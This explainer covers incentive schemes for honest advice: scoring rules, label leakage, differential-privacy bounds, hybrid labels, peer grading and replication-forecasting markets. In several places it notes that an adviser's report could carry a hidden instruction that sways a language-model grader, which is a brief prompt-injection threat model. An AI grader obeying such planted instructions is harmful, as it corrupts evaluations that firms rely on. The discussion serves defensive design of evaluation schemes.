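| Result | Value to the firm | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
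| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

When all four results are listed separately, the old software is worth 7.6 on average and the new 7.45, so the firm should keep the old. Suppose instead that an adviser merges some results into groups, and the firm treats the results within each group as equally likely. Merging the two kinds of success doesn't change the decision. Merging the two kinds of failure as well makes the new software look better, by 7.75 to 7.4, even though every figure the adviser gave was true.

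Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single adviser reveal the details that matter. Sometimes no detail would change the decision, so the rule must give its highest score to the least informative report. The adviser can then give such a report even when it leaves out a detail that would change the decision, because the firm sees only the result of the choice it made.

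Their second-opinion mechanism adds a challenger, who may further split the opening adviser's grouping of the results. S₁ and S₂ measure the simplicity of the opener's and challenger's groupings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The opener gets 2S₁ − S₂, minus 4 if the challenger's extra detail changes the firm's decision, and the challenger gets the negative of that. The opener therefore loses more by omitting detail that changes the decision than it could gain by simplifying. In equilibrium, the opener gives the simplest grouping for which no further detail would change the decision, and the challenger repeats it. For the software, merging the two successes and keeping the failures separate would meet this standard.

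In the rebuttal mechanism, the opener can answer the challenge with more detail. Suppose the opener puts all four results into one group. The two options then look identical, and the firm keeps the old software by default. The challenger could separate successes from failures, which makes the new software look better, but the opener could reply by separating minor from major failures, which brings the firm back to the old software. Since the challenge would fail, the challenger has no reason to make it. The mechanism therefore produces the simplest report that leads to the fully informed decision, and in this case that report contains no information. A firm that wants to know why it is making a choice is better served by the second-opinion version.

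Both versions assume that the advisers know the same things and that the firm already has an expert forecast to simplify. Hudson and colleagues can also obtain the forecast itself by adding a sequential form of the joint score, but the number of points at stake may become very large. If two forecasts differ by 0.01 and would lead to different decisions, their formula multiplies the Brier score by 80,000. About 800 points would then depend on the result, compared with 4 for changing the firm's decision.

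### Pixels and unit tests

Hudson and colleagues first tried the second-opinion rewards on pictures of handwritten digits. One program chose which pixels to show, and another, the judge, named the digit. After training, the first program revealed an average of 34.9 pixels out of 784, and the judge was right 98.6 per cent of the time. For two pictures under the same mask, the first program revealed 54.3 pixels, and the judge was just as accurate.

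The mechanism is supposed to produce reports that further detail wouldn't overturn, and the basic training did much worse by that standard. Hudson and colleagues tested each mask by searching for up to 32 extra pixels that would substantially change the judge's answer, and by checking the answer against the full picture. Only 41 per cent of the single-digit masks passed. A stricter version of the training raised this to 91 per cent, but the masks grew to 71.5 pixels. For pairs of pictures, the pass rate rose from 18 to 84 per cent, while the masks grew from 47 to 126 pixels.

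They also asked language models to write unit tests, small checks that a program gives the right output, to help a judge choose between two faulty programs. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 judged from the results without seeing the programs. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. A prompt that insisted on brevity and relevance cut this to just under two, but the judge made more mistakes. Describing one of the two mechanisms balanced brevity and accuracy better than any plain request. When the prompt explained the rebuttal rewards, for example, the model wrote 2.5 tests on average, and the judge chose the better program 86 per cent of the time. No challenger replied, so this experiment measured how the model responded to a description of the competition.

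In a final experiment, Hudson and colleagues trained eight smaller models with actual second-opinion rewards. On new problems, six of them wrote fewer tests than before. IBM's Granite 4.2 8B, for instance, went from 5.2 to 2.5. The judges' accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, by between 1 and 9 percentage points, though the researchers describe it as close to flat. Only the largest drop was statistically significant. It occurred in the model that ended up with the fewest tests, 1.8 on average, which may have been too few.

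## How much influence over a label can a payment scheme withstand?

Few labels are completely independent of the adviser being scored. The engineer who certifies a migration may have heard the adviser's opinion, and an evidence market counts the scored trader's own documents. Della Penna proposes a common scale for such cases, which compares how much an adviser could distort the label with how much the adviser would lose by lying.

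### The distance between two labels

The scale uses total variation, which measures the distance between two probability distributions as the largest difference in the probability of any event. If a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and a loaded one with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.1. With more than two possible results, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each result. If one engineer grades migrations good, fair or poor with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is also 0.1.

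Total variation also measures how easily a single observation lets you tell the distributions apart. Suppose you see one toss and call the coin loaded if it lands heads. You will be wrong about the fair coin 50 per cent of the time and about the loaded one 40 per cent. *Picture the Epsilon* (Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that total variation equals 1 minus the smallest possible sum of these two error rates. Here, that is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

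Leakage, ε, is the largest distance between the label the firm uses and the external label it has declared, over all possible reports, decisions and states of the evidence. Suppose the firm declares that an independent engineer's verdict is the standard, but uses the verdict of an engineer who has read the adviser's report. Then ε is the largest possible difference between the two engineers' chances of recording a success.

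### The condition for honest advice

The effect of leakage on pay depends on L, the difference between the largest and smallest payments the formula can produce. If two label distributions are ε apart, the expected payment for a given report differs by at most Lε. The difference is largest when ε of probability moves from the lowest-paying label to the highest-paying one. L is infinite for the logarithmic score unless the firm caps the score.

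Honest advice pays best if

m > D + 2Lε.

Here m is the least an adviser would lose in expected score by lying under the external label, and D is the most the adviser could gain outside the score by changing the decision. The proof is short:

1. Under the external label, honest advice beats any lie by at least m.
2. Replacing that label with the one in use can lower the honest adviser's expected pay by at most Lε and raise the liar's by at most Lε. Honest advice is still ahead by at least m − 2Lε.
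3. The liar can gain at most D elsewhere, so honest advice wins if m − 2Lε is greater than D.

Suppose the firm asks an adviser to predict whether each plan will pass an independent audit. It awards 1 point for a prediction that matches the label and nothing otherwise, so L is 1. If the adviser is always at least 60 per cent sure, an honest prediction earns at least 0.6 points on average and the opposite prediction at most 0.4, so m is 0.2. Changing the decision is worth up to 0.05 points to the adviser.

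If ε is 0.15, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, and the condition fails. If ε is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.15 and the condition holds. The firm can tolerate any leakage below 0.075. Reducing leakage from 0.15 to 0.10 would cost the firm money without securing a guarantee.

### Why the factor is 2

Della Penna gives an example in which the loss reaches the full 2Lε, so no smaller factor works in general. The adviser again earns 1 point for a matching prediction, and the true chance of success is one half. With a clean label, either prediction earns 0.5 on average. The formula treats a forecast of exactly one half as a prediction of failure.

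First, suppose the adviser can influence the label. Predicting success raises the chance of a recorded success to 0.5 + ε, while predicting failure has no effect. Predicting success then earns ε more than the honest forecast, and this gain is half the bound.

Now suppose the adviser can't influence the label, but the evaluator is biased and records a success with probability 0.5 + ε whatever the adviser says. Predicting success still earns 0.5 + ε, but the honest forecast earns 0.5 − ε, so an adviser who panders to the evaluator gains 2ε. The other half of the bound comes from the bias reducing the pay for honest advice.

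The same thing can happen to the firm. Suppose a plan would pass the independent audit with probability 0.6, but the engineer who makes the label dislikes the contractor and passes it with probability 0.45. An honest prediction of a pass earns 0.45, while predicting a fail earns 0.55. Lying therefore gains 0.10, which equals 2Lε − m when ε is 0.15.

A firm worried only about manipulation could measure the largest distance between the labels that any two reports would produce. Moving the label can then reduce the advantage of honest advice by at most L times that distance. But this narrower measure would not capture the engineer's dislike of the contractor.

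### Small lies in forecasts

The condition works better for recommendations and yes-or-no predictions than for forecasts. Under the Brier score, the expected loss from shifting an honest forecast by 0.01 is only 0.0001, and smaller lies lose even less. Because the loss from lying can be arbitrarily close to zero, the condition fails for any positive leakage.

The proof still applies to each lie separately, so it rules out any lie that would cost the adviser more than D + 2Lε under a clean label. If D is zero, L is 1 and ε is 0.01, the adviser has no reason to report a forecast more than 0.14 from the truth.

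That limit can be very conservative. For a forecast q, the Brier payments for success and failure differ by only |2q − 1|. If the true chance is one half, the honest forecast earns the same whatever the label, so leakage can't reduce its pay. A lie of size x gains at most 2xε from leakage and loses x² in expected pay, so it is profitable only if x is below 2ε, which is 0.02 in this example. A firm should calculate this for its own formula before spending much to reduce leakage.

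### When larger payments don't help

If the firm multiplies all payments by c, then m and L grow by the same factor but D stays the same. The condition becomes

c(m − 2Lε) > D.

Larger payments can outweigh any fixed interest in the decision, but only if m is greater than 2Lε.

| Leakage | m − 2Lε | Does the condition hold at present payments? | Payments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | Yes | More than half the present level |
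| 0.09 | 0.02 | No | More than 2.5 times the present level |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | No | No payment is large enough |

In the last row, raising payments increases the reward for lying. An adviser who panders to the engineer's dislike of the contractor gains $100 per prediction if a point is worth $1,000, and $1,000 if a point is worth $10,000. Larger payments also fail if the adviser's outside interest grows with them, as it might for a contractor whose contract depends on the firm's total budget.

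### Cancelling an adviser's interest in the decision

The firm can reduce D by subtracting from the adviser's payment whatever the adviser gains from the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls this a compensation rule. In his example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in a park and hiring a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

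Suppose the forecaster gets a $50 kickback if the mayor hires the hall, which she will do if the forecast chance of rain reaches 0.4. The mayor pays $1,000 × (1 − (q − y)²), where q is the forecast and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3 can report 0.4, which lowers the expected payment by $10 but brings in the $50 kickback. If the mayor subtracts $50 from the payment whenever she hires the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback, and the forecaster loses $10 on average by lying.

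Boutilier proves that, when the principal knows the expert's interests, every proper compensation rule is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor can keep her threshold secret as long as she promises to subtract from the score whatever the forecaster gains from the decision she makes.

The forecaster may refuse such terms. If the kickback were $5,000 and she expected the mayor to hire the hall anyway, she would do better to give no forecast and keep the money. To be sure she took part, the mayor would have to guarantee her about $5,000 in total, even if the ceremony took place in the park. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests match the principal's or are small compared with the principal's stake. The principal could also use people who have to take part, such as employees.

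The mayor may know only that the kickback is between $40 and $60. If she subtracts $50 and the true figure is $60, the forecaster still gains $10 when she hires the hall. In general, if the principal knows each benefit to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the principal always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle. A leftover gain of $10 could make it worthwhile for the forecaster to misstate the forecast by up to 0.1. But this changes the mayor's choice only if it moves the forecast across 0.4. Near that point she finds the two venues about equally good, so she loses little by choosing the wrong one.

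Boutilier assumes that everyone will see whether it rains, wherever the ceremony takes place. A firm that sees only the result of the plan it runs would need to combine the deduction with another label, such as an audit of both plans. Combining it with peer reports may be harder. According to *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023), no known peer prediction method handled interests outside the mechanism.

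### Testing for leakage

If a language model grades the migration, the firm can test how much the adviser's report affects the grade by running the grader 200 times with the report and 200 times without it, keeping the decision, the logs and the other advisers' evidence the same. If the migration passes 62 per cent of the time with the report and 50 per cent without it, the estimated shift is 0.12. Allowing for chance, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the shift is at least 0.04. It can also swap in other reports or black out parts of the original.

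These tests give a lower bound on leakage, because ε depends on the most influential report an adviser could write. The report in the test might shift the result by 0.12, while one with a hidden instruction to the grader might shift it by 0.9. With a pass-or-fail label, enough runs would also give an upper bound for the reports the firm tried, but not for others. Privacy researchers face the same problem when they can only observe a system's outputs, so *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) tests only selected pairs of inputs.

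A label with many possible values, such as a written verdict, is harder to test. The firm can train a program to guess from each verdict whether the grader saw the report, then measure its errors on new verdicts, because it can find accidental patterns in the ones it has already seen. After an allowance for chance, those errors give a lower bound on the report's influence. Even if the program does no better than guessing, a better program might succeed. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013) shows that the number of samples needed to tell whether two distributions are identical or a given distance apart grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible values.

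Deleting or swapping reports can't reveal a constant bias. The engineer who dislikes the contractor passes the plan 45 per cent of the time whatever the report says, so the test would show no effect even though ε is 0.15. To find this bias, the firm has to compare at least a sample of the engineer's verdicts with the independent audit it declared as its standard.

### Limiting leakage by design

The firm can get an upper limit that covers every report only by designing the labeling process so that no report can change the label much. It can do this with differential privacy, which was developed to keep a database's answers from revealing individual records. A labeling process is δ-differentially private in the adviser's report if changing the report never multiplies the probability of any set of labels by more than e^δ.

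Della Penna proves that such a process has leakage of at most 1 − e^(−δ), compared with the same process run without the report. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (Ghazi and Issa, 2023) gives a tighter limit of (e^δ − 1)/(e^δ + 1). If δ is 0.1, Della Penna's limit of 0.095 exceeds the firm's tolerance of 0.075, but the tighter limit of 0.050 is within it.

Suppose the label depends on 100 separate checks, and the firm makes sure that the adviser's report can influence at most one of them. Instead of passing every plan that succeeds on at least 60 checks, the firm passes a plan with s successful checks with probability

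1/(1 + e^(−0.1(s − 60))).

This process is 0.1-differentially private in the report. A plan that succeeds on 90 of the 100 checks passes 95 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds on 30 passes 5 per cent. But if one grader reads the report and decides all of the checks, the guarantee weakens to δ = 10, which is practically useless.

The firm can't get the same benefit by reversing finished verdicts at random. If it reverses each verdict with probability f, the leakage and the score margin both shrink to 1 − 2f of their original size, which has the same effect on the condition as cutting all the payments. In the example with 100 checks, the random element is small compared with the evidence as a whole but large compared with the one check the report can influence. Even so, it may reduce the margin somewhat, and Della Penna leaves the exact amount to future work.

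If privacy keeps any one report from affecting the result much, an adviser gains little by lying but also little by telling the truth, so privacy alone doesn't make advisers honest. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) explains that a scheme can avoid this problem if people's payoffs also depend directly on what they reported. A score does this by comparing the adviser's own forecast with the label.

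The firm also can't confirm a supplier's privacy guarantee just by running the grader many times. A verdict might be extremely rare after one report and impossible after another, which would break the guarantee without showing up in tests. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) prove in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that nobody can verify pure differential privacy, the kind used here, from outputs alone. Tests can verify weaker versions in principle, but they require an impractical number of runs at the strict settings people usually want. The firm therefore needs to inspect how the grader works.

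### Constructing an external label for any scheme

Della Penna shows how to construct an external label from any scheme, even if the firm never declared one. The firm runs the same labeling process with what he calls a ghost, a substitute report drawn at random from a collection fixed in advance, so the resulting label can't depend on what the adviser wrote.

Suppose that, for the same migration, the grader records success with probability 0.7 after a glowing report and 0.5 after a gloomy one. An external label must have the same probability after either report. The best choice is 0.6, which is 0.1 away from both. If the firm always substitutes the gloomy report, the constructed label's probability is 0.5 and the leakage is 0.2, twice the minimum. If the firm instead picks one of the two reports at random with equal probability, the label's probability is 0.6 and the leakage is 0.1.

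The same reasoning works in general. The constructed label is an average of the labels that different reports would produce, so its distance from any of them is at most the largest distance between two of them. Any external label must be at least half that distance from one of the two labels that are farthest apart. The constructed label's leakage is therefore at most twice the minimum.

This lets the firm apply the condition to any scheme, but it doesn't make the constructed label a good one. A grader who tosses a coin has zero leakage relative to its ghost, but m is also zero. For the engineer who dislikes the contractor, the constructed label includes the dislike, so leakage falls from 0.15 to zero. But m also falls, from 0.2 to −0.1, so the scheme still doesn't reward honesty. The firm has to measure m and ε against the same external label.

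### Wrong labels and groups of advisers

A label with no leakage can still measure the wrong thing, as the audit did when it favored plan B for its paperwork. The condition concerns whether an adviser will forecast the declared label honestly, so the firm has to check separately whether that label is related to success.

The condition also assumes that only one adviser changes a report while the others stay honest, so it doesn't rule out collusion, even between peers whose labels have no leakage. If one person may be reporting under two names, the firm should delete both reports together in the leakage test, because deleting only one would miss the other's influence on the label.

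A label that is differentially private in every adviser's report also has some protection against groups. Pai and Roth explain that when k people change their reports together, the guarantee weakens from δ to kδ. If δ is 0.1, one adviser can shift the label by at most 0.05, but five acting together could shift it by up to 0.24.

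## Does combining several labels make a better one?

A firm that can't find one good label may have several mediocre ones, such as hidden tests, an auditor who is usually right, and a few advisers who can comment on each other's work. Della Penna notes that many institutions are in this position. A research grant leads to publications, but only after a long delay, and content moderators have the text of a policy, each other's judgments and the results of appeals. Combining such sources into a hybrid label can add information, but it can also give the adviser more ways to influence the label.

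### What a second label adds

Suppose plan A is equally likely to be sound or unsound. An adviser who inspects it gets a reading that is right 80 per cent of the time. An auditor is also right 80 per cent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. The firm scores the adviser's forecast of the audit with a logarithmic rule. After a favorable reading, the adviser forecasts a 0.68 chance of a pass and expects a score of −0.627. An adviser who skipped the inspection can only forecast 0.5 and expects −0.693, so inspecting raises the expected score by 0.066.

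Now the firm hires a second, equally good auditor and asks the adviser to forecast every combination of the two verdicts. After a favorable reading, the adviser gives two passes a probability of 0.52 and each of the other three combinations 0.16. This makes the inspection worth 0.100 points. If the second label simply copied the first audit, the inspection would still be worth 0.066.

Della Penna gives the general formula. Write s for what the adviser knows, R for what a lazy or misleading report would still reveal of it, Y for the first label and V for the second. The honest adviser's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

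I(Y; s | R) + I(V; s | Y, R).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another, given whatever appears after the bar. The second term measures what V adds. It is zero when V is a photocopy, and also when V checks something the adviser knows nothing about, such as whether the contractor's invoices are in order.

A component can be useless alone and still improve a combined label. Suppose the auditor is always right when the full logs are available and right 60 per cent of the time when they aren't, and the two cases are equally common. Knowing whether the auditor had the logs doesn't by itself help anyone judge the plan, but it helps them judge how far to trust the audit. Adding this fact to the label improves it about as much as adding a second auditor would.

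| Label | What an inspection adds to the expected score | Payment per point needed to cover a $500 inspection |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | 0.066 | $7,500 |
| One audit and a photocopy of it | 0.066 | $7,500 |
| One audit and whether the auditor had the logs | 0.100 | $5,000 |
| Two independent audits | 0.100 | $5,000 |
| The plan's real condition | 0.193 | $2,600 |

The firm could make the photocopy look useful by scoring the adviser against each document separately and adding the scores. The inspection would then be worth 0.133 points, but only because the firm would be counting the same test twice.

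### Counting one source twice

Photocopies are easy to spot, but two consultants who have read the same test log may look like separate sources. If the log is right 80 per cent of the time and both consultants call the plan sound because of it, the plan has a 0.8 chance of being sound. A firm that treats their reports as independent would calculate

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94.

The same mistake can make a majority label less accurate than expected. Suppose the firm takes the majority of an audit and the two consultants' reports. It assumes these are three independent opinions, each right 80 per cent of the time, which would make the majority right 89.6 per cent of the time. But the consultants always agree, so they outvote the auditor whenever the auditor disagrees with them. The label is right only 80 per cent of the time, and the audit the firm paid for can't affect it.

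If the firm then corrects the score for the label's errors, using Liu and Chen's formula with an error rate of 10.4 per cent instead of 20, it will push the forecasts toward a half. An adviser who believes a plan has a 0.9 chance of being sound gets the best expected score by reporting 0.80, and one who believes 0.25 gets it by reporting 0.31. To avoid this, the firm needs to ask where each report came from before counting the votes. Using several language models doesn't remove the problem, since they often make the same mistakes.

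### How leakage adds up

Extra components can also increase leakage, the distance between the label in use and a clean one. In the earlier example, with a score margin of 0.2, a decision interest of 0.05 and payments between 0 and 1, the firm could tolerate any leakage below 0.075. Suppose it combines hidden tests (leakage 0.02), an audit (0.03) and an engineer's verdict (0.05). Della Penna proves that if the components are independent given the reports and the decision, the hybrid's leakage is at most the sum of theirs, here 0.10. The firm could have relied on any one of the three, but it has no guarantee for the combination unless the extra information also raises the score margin.

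The leakages add because we can replace three clean components with the real ones one at a time, and each replacement shifts the joint distribution by at most that component's leakage. Combining the three results into a single label can't increase the total shift, because the label can change only if at least one of the results does.

The hybrid may leak less than the sum of its checks, depending on how the firm combines the results. Suppose an adviser can shift the probability that a plan passes by 0.05 on each of three checks. If each check would otherwise pass the plan half the time and the majority decides, the adviser can shift the probability that the hybrid passes it by 0.075. If no check would otherwise find a fault, but one finding is enough to fail the plan, the adviser can shift that probability by 0.143, close to the sum of 0.15.

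A new component improves the firm's guarantee only if it raises the score margin by more than 2L times the leakage it adds, where L is the range of the payments. In this example, a check that raises both the margin and the leakage by 0.02 would make the guarantee worse, because the margin would have to rise by 0.04 just to offset the added leakage.

### Two fair coins that reveal a lie

The sum rule can fail completely if the components aren't independent. Della Penna's counterexample uses two bits, which can be read as the verdicts of two graders who each pass half of all plans. The firm records a label of 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they match. If the graders were independent, the label would be 1 half the time. But the second grader sees the first one's verdict. It copies that verdict after an honest report and reverses it after a dishonest one, perhaps because the dishonest report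 contains a hidden instruction.

| | First grader passes the plan | Second grader passes the plan | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent graders | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Real graders, honest report | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Real graders, dishonest report | 50% | 50% | Always |

If the firm tested each grader separately, it would find no leakage in either. But the combined label depends entirely on whether the adviser lied, and its leakage is 0.5. An honest adviser who forecasts 0.5, which would be right if the graders were independent, gets a Brier score of −0.25 every time, while a dishonest one who forecasts 1 gets a perfect 0.

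The firm can prevent this by giving the graders separate models, separate random numbers and no access to each other's work. Otherwise it has to test the combined label itself, not just its parts. Differential privacy also gives a guarantee, even if later graders see earlier verdicts, because it limits how much the report can change each grader's probabilities given everything that came before. The second grader here breaks every such limit, since the report can make a verdict certain or impossible. If three graders each meet a privacy limit of δ = 0.05, the combined label meets a limit of 0.15. Its leakage is then at most 0.0749, just within the firm's tolerance.

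### Using the best label at random

The firm could instead keep its labels separate and use the best one only some of the time. Suppose an independent audit costs $2,000, while the certifying engineer's verdict costs $200 but has a leakage ε of 0.15. The firm uses the audit with probability p and the engineer's verdict otherwise, which reduces the overall leakage to (1 − p)ε. With m for the score margin and D for the decision interest, honest advice pays best if

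m > D + 2L(1 − p)ε.

Solving for p gives

p > 1 − (m − D)/(2Lε).

Della Penna defines p* as the right-hand side, or zero if that is negative. With m = 0.2, D = 0.05, L = 1 and ε = 0.15, p* = 1 − 0.15/0.30 = 0.5.

We can check this with the engineer who dislikes the contractor and passes a plan 45 per cent of the time, when the audit would pass it 60 per cent of the time. If the firm uses the engineer's verdict half the time and the audit the other half, the plan passes 52.5 per cent of the time. Honestly predicting a pass then earns 0.525 points on average, and predicting a failure earns 0.475. The 0.05 difference equals what the adviser could gain by changing the decision, so the firm needs to audit slightly more than half the time.

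This costs about $1,100 per settlement on average, or $120 for each percentage point of leakage removed. Audits also make small improvements worth paying for. Cutting the engineer's leakage from 0.15 to 0.10 gave no guarantee when the firm relied on the engineer alone, but with audits it lowers p* to 0.25 and saves $450 per settlement. Multiplying the payments by ten lowers p* to 0.35, but no payment can bring it below one third, because larger payments also increase the reward for pandering to the engineer.

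The firm may do better to ignore the engineer and pay a flat fee whenever it doesn't audit. Honesty then has an advantage of 0.2 when there is an audit and zero otherwise, so 0.2p must exceed 0.05. Auditing just over a quarter of the time is enough and costs about $500. The engineer's verdict is worse than no label because it gives a false prediction an advantage of 0.10. A leaky label reduces the audits needed only if m is greater than 2Lε. At a leakage of 0.09, using the engineer's verdict between audits would lower the required audit rate to about 17 per cent, but the total cost would still be about $500 at these prices.

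Audits work only if the adviser can't predict them. If the firm audits every other week, the adviser can be honest in those weeks and pander to the engineer in the rest. If it audits only forecasts above 0.8, the adviser can avoid an audit by reporting 0.79. Della Penna therefore requires the firm to choose audits by a lottery that doesn't depend on the report, the decision or anything the adviser knows. The firm could draw numbers from a public random source after the report is in.

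Collecting both labels and fining the adviser when the labels disagree is less reliable. If the auditor and an unbiased engineer each independently pass a plan 60 per cent of the time, they disagree 48 per cent of the time by chance. If the engineer who dislikes the contractor replaces the unbiased one, the disagreement rate rises only to 51 per cent.

### Are peers useful between checks?

A teacher who has students grade each other's essays can ask a teaching assistant to check some of the grades. When a grade isn't checked, the teacher can reward students for agreeing with one another or give them a fixed reward. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found that the fixed reward can encourage honest grading with fewer checks than rewarding agreement.

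In their model, a student can read an essay carefully or glance at something irrelevant that everyone can see, such as its length. Suppose the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 4.5 cents, and careful students and the assistant are each right 80 per cent of the time about whether an essay is good. If the teacher uses the earlier method of comparing answers across many items, careful students again expect $0.18 each, and students who all grade by length expect $0.50 each. If the teacher instead compares each student's answers with the assistant's, a careful student still expects $0.18, but one who grades by length expects nothing.

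With a fixed reward for unchecked essays, a student gains from reading carefully if 0.18p is greater than 0.045, where p is the share of grades the assistant checks. The assistant therefore needs to check more than 25 per cent of the grades. This threshold doesn't depend on what other students do, so honest grading is a dominant strategy once it is met.

With peer scoring for unchecked essays, a student expects to earn $0.135 after the cost of reading if everyone grades carefully, and 0.5(1 − p) dollars if everyone grades by length, where p is the share of grades the assistant checks. Careful grading pays everyone at least as well only if the assistant checks 73 per cent or more of the grades. The assistant would have to check 80 per cent to make reading worthwhile for one student while the others still grade by length. Multiplying every reward by ten lowers the required rate to 2.5 per cent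 with fixed rewards, but only to about 65 per cent with peer scoring.

Gao and colleagues prove that the simple scheme never needs more checks if, with free reading and no checks, students can settle on grading by the irrelevant feature and all do at least as well as they would by being honest. They show that every peer-prediction method they knew of met this condition, provided it worked without advance knowledge of how grades are distributed. (For some of the methods, they also had to assume a symmetric scoring rule.)

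The comparison sets a demanding standard for peer scoring. If students already expect each other to read carefully, peer scoring makes careful reading worthwhile without any checks. The simple scheme is better for a teacher who can't count on that expectation. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the teacher nothing, which is true of marks and badges but not of money paid by a firm. They also assume that the assistant is noisy but unbiased, and that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the grades. They suggest that checking suspicious patterns of grades more often might make peer scoring more efficient, but students might then learn which grades to avoid.

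Gao and colleagues report that a simple peer-grading scheme of this kind worked well in a large class over three years. They also describe an alternative in which trusted graders check a top layer of students, who serve as the standard for the layer below, and so on. Honest grading is then the only equilibrium, but every student has to know which layer they are in.

### Forecasting which studies will replicate

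The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) faced a similar problem with SCORE, a program it began in 2019 to get credibility scores for thousands of findings in the social and behavioral sciences. Testing a finding properly means replicating the study, or repeating it with new data, which is too expensive to do for every paper. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team called Replication Markets collected forecasts on about 3,000 claims, of which SCORE expected to test about 5 per cent. At that rate, someone who forecast ten claims had a 60 per cent chance of having none of them tested.

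The team used different labels for surveys and markets. Each monthly round began with a week of surveys, followed by two weeks of trading. The team scored the surveys with Liu and Chen's method, using a noisy label built from other people's forecasts, so it could award prizes each month without waiting about a year for the replications. The market shares paid out only on claims that researchers tested. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, explain that SCORE chose these claims by stratified random sampling, so traders couldn't influence which ones were tested. They also suggest testing doubtful claims more often in future and dividing each payoff by the claim's chance of selection.

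In an initial round, about replication rates for whole fields and periods, the 24 people with the best survey scores shared $960, with $80 each for the top six, according to Gordon and colleagues. The team held back another $4,320 for the traders until the replications were complete. Liu and Chen's method rewards honesty when people want the highest expected score, but prizes for rank can encourage them to gamble. Suppose someone believes a claim has a 0.6 chance of replicating and needs a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to win. Under the Brier score plus 1, an honest forecast earns at most 0.84, while forecasting certain replication earns 1 if the claim replicates.

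Gao and colleagues' result might suggest paying a flat fee for the surveys and basing all the prizes on real replications, but their model leaves out the delay, and the team was worried that people would lose interest. Liu and colleagues report that participation rose after the monthly prizes began, although they had no comparison group.

In 2021 the team paid traders $142,000 for 121 questions, including 12 about overall replication rates and 30 about papers on COVID-19, according to *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021). One trader who made about $10,000 started with a statistical model of which studies would replicate, then found it more profitable to predict how prices would move. Paying out on real replications didn't prevent this, because traders could sell their shares at a profit before the payout.

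SCORE also had forecasts from repliCATS, a project whose participants discussed the claims in groups. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked both projects' forecasts against 37 replications. Replication Markets classified 73 per cent of the claims correctly and repliCATS 68 per cent. Each had a 76 per cent chance of giving a higher forecast to a claim that replicated than to one that didn't. With only 37 tests, an observed accuracy of 73 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 85 per cent, so the difference in accuracy isn't evidence that either method was better. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 78 per cent for Replication Markets and 76 per cent for repliCATS, using the most favorable measure for each. None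 of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective.

These results are similar to those of earlier projects, whose markets correctly predicted 73 per cent of 104 replications. The team had hoped to beat 80 per cent, according to its recruitment post, *Help forecast study replication in this social science*. Other recent results are weaker. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the real results, while average survey answers had a correlation of 0.26. They concluded that replicating a study is much more informative than forecasting the result.

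In the initial round, the team's main survey and market forecasts had a correlation of 0.935 across 12 questions about replication rates. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because 64 per cent of the traders had also completed the survey, so many people's opinions counted twice. A high correlation also does not rule out a large error. One way of weighting the survey answers by their scores had a correlation of 0.963 with the market prices but put the overall replication rate at 31 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in the market and 49 per cent in the simple survey average.

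The actual rate, counted by paper, was also 49 per cent. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of the 274 claims tested, or 55 per cent, replicated. The claims came from 164 papers, and each counted as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and followed the original pattern. Thirteen different criteria gave success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent, so even after a replication, whether a forecast was right could depend on the organizers' choice of criterion.

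## How closely do scores from substitute labels match scores from real outcomes?

After a forecasting tournament, researchers can score each forecaster twice, once against a substitute label based on the other forecasters' predictions and once against what happened. Comparing the scores mainly shows whether the substitute ranks honest advisers correctly, which matters to a firm deciding whom to hire again. It is much weaker evidence of whether advisers would stay honest if the substitute decided their pay.

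A substitute label can preserve an adviser's reason to report honestly and still make it much harder to tell which adviser is better. Suppose two advisers forecast many plans that each have a 0.25 chance of success. One reports 0.25 every time and the other reports 0.35. Under the Brier score, the first adviser's expected score is better by 0.01 per plan. The expected advantage is still 0.01 if the firm instead uses the auditor who is right two times in three and corrects the score for the known errors, so the first adviser has as much reason as before to report 0.25. But chance affects the corrected scores much more. The better adviser has about an 84 per cent chance of being ahead after 75 plans scored on real outcomes, and it takes about 875 plans to reach the same chance with the corrected audit.

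Closeness to the crowd's average, by contrast, may rank honest forecasters fairly well. But if the firm paid forecasters for it, they could all agree on a number beforehand and collect the full amount.

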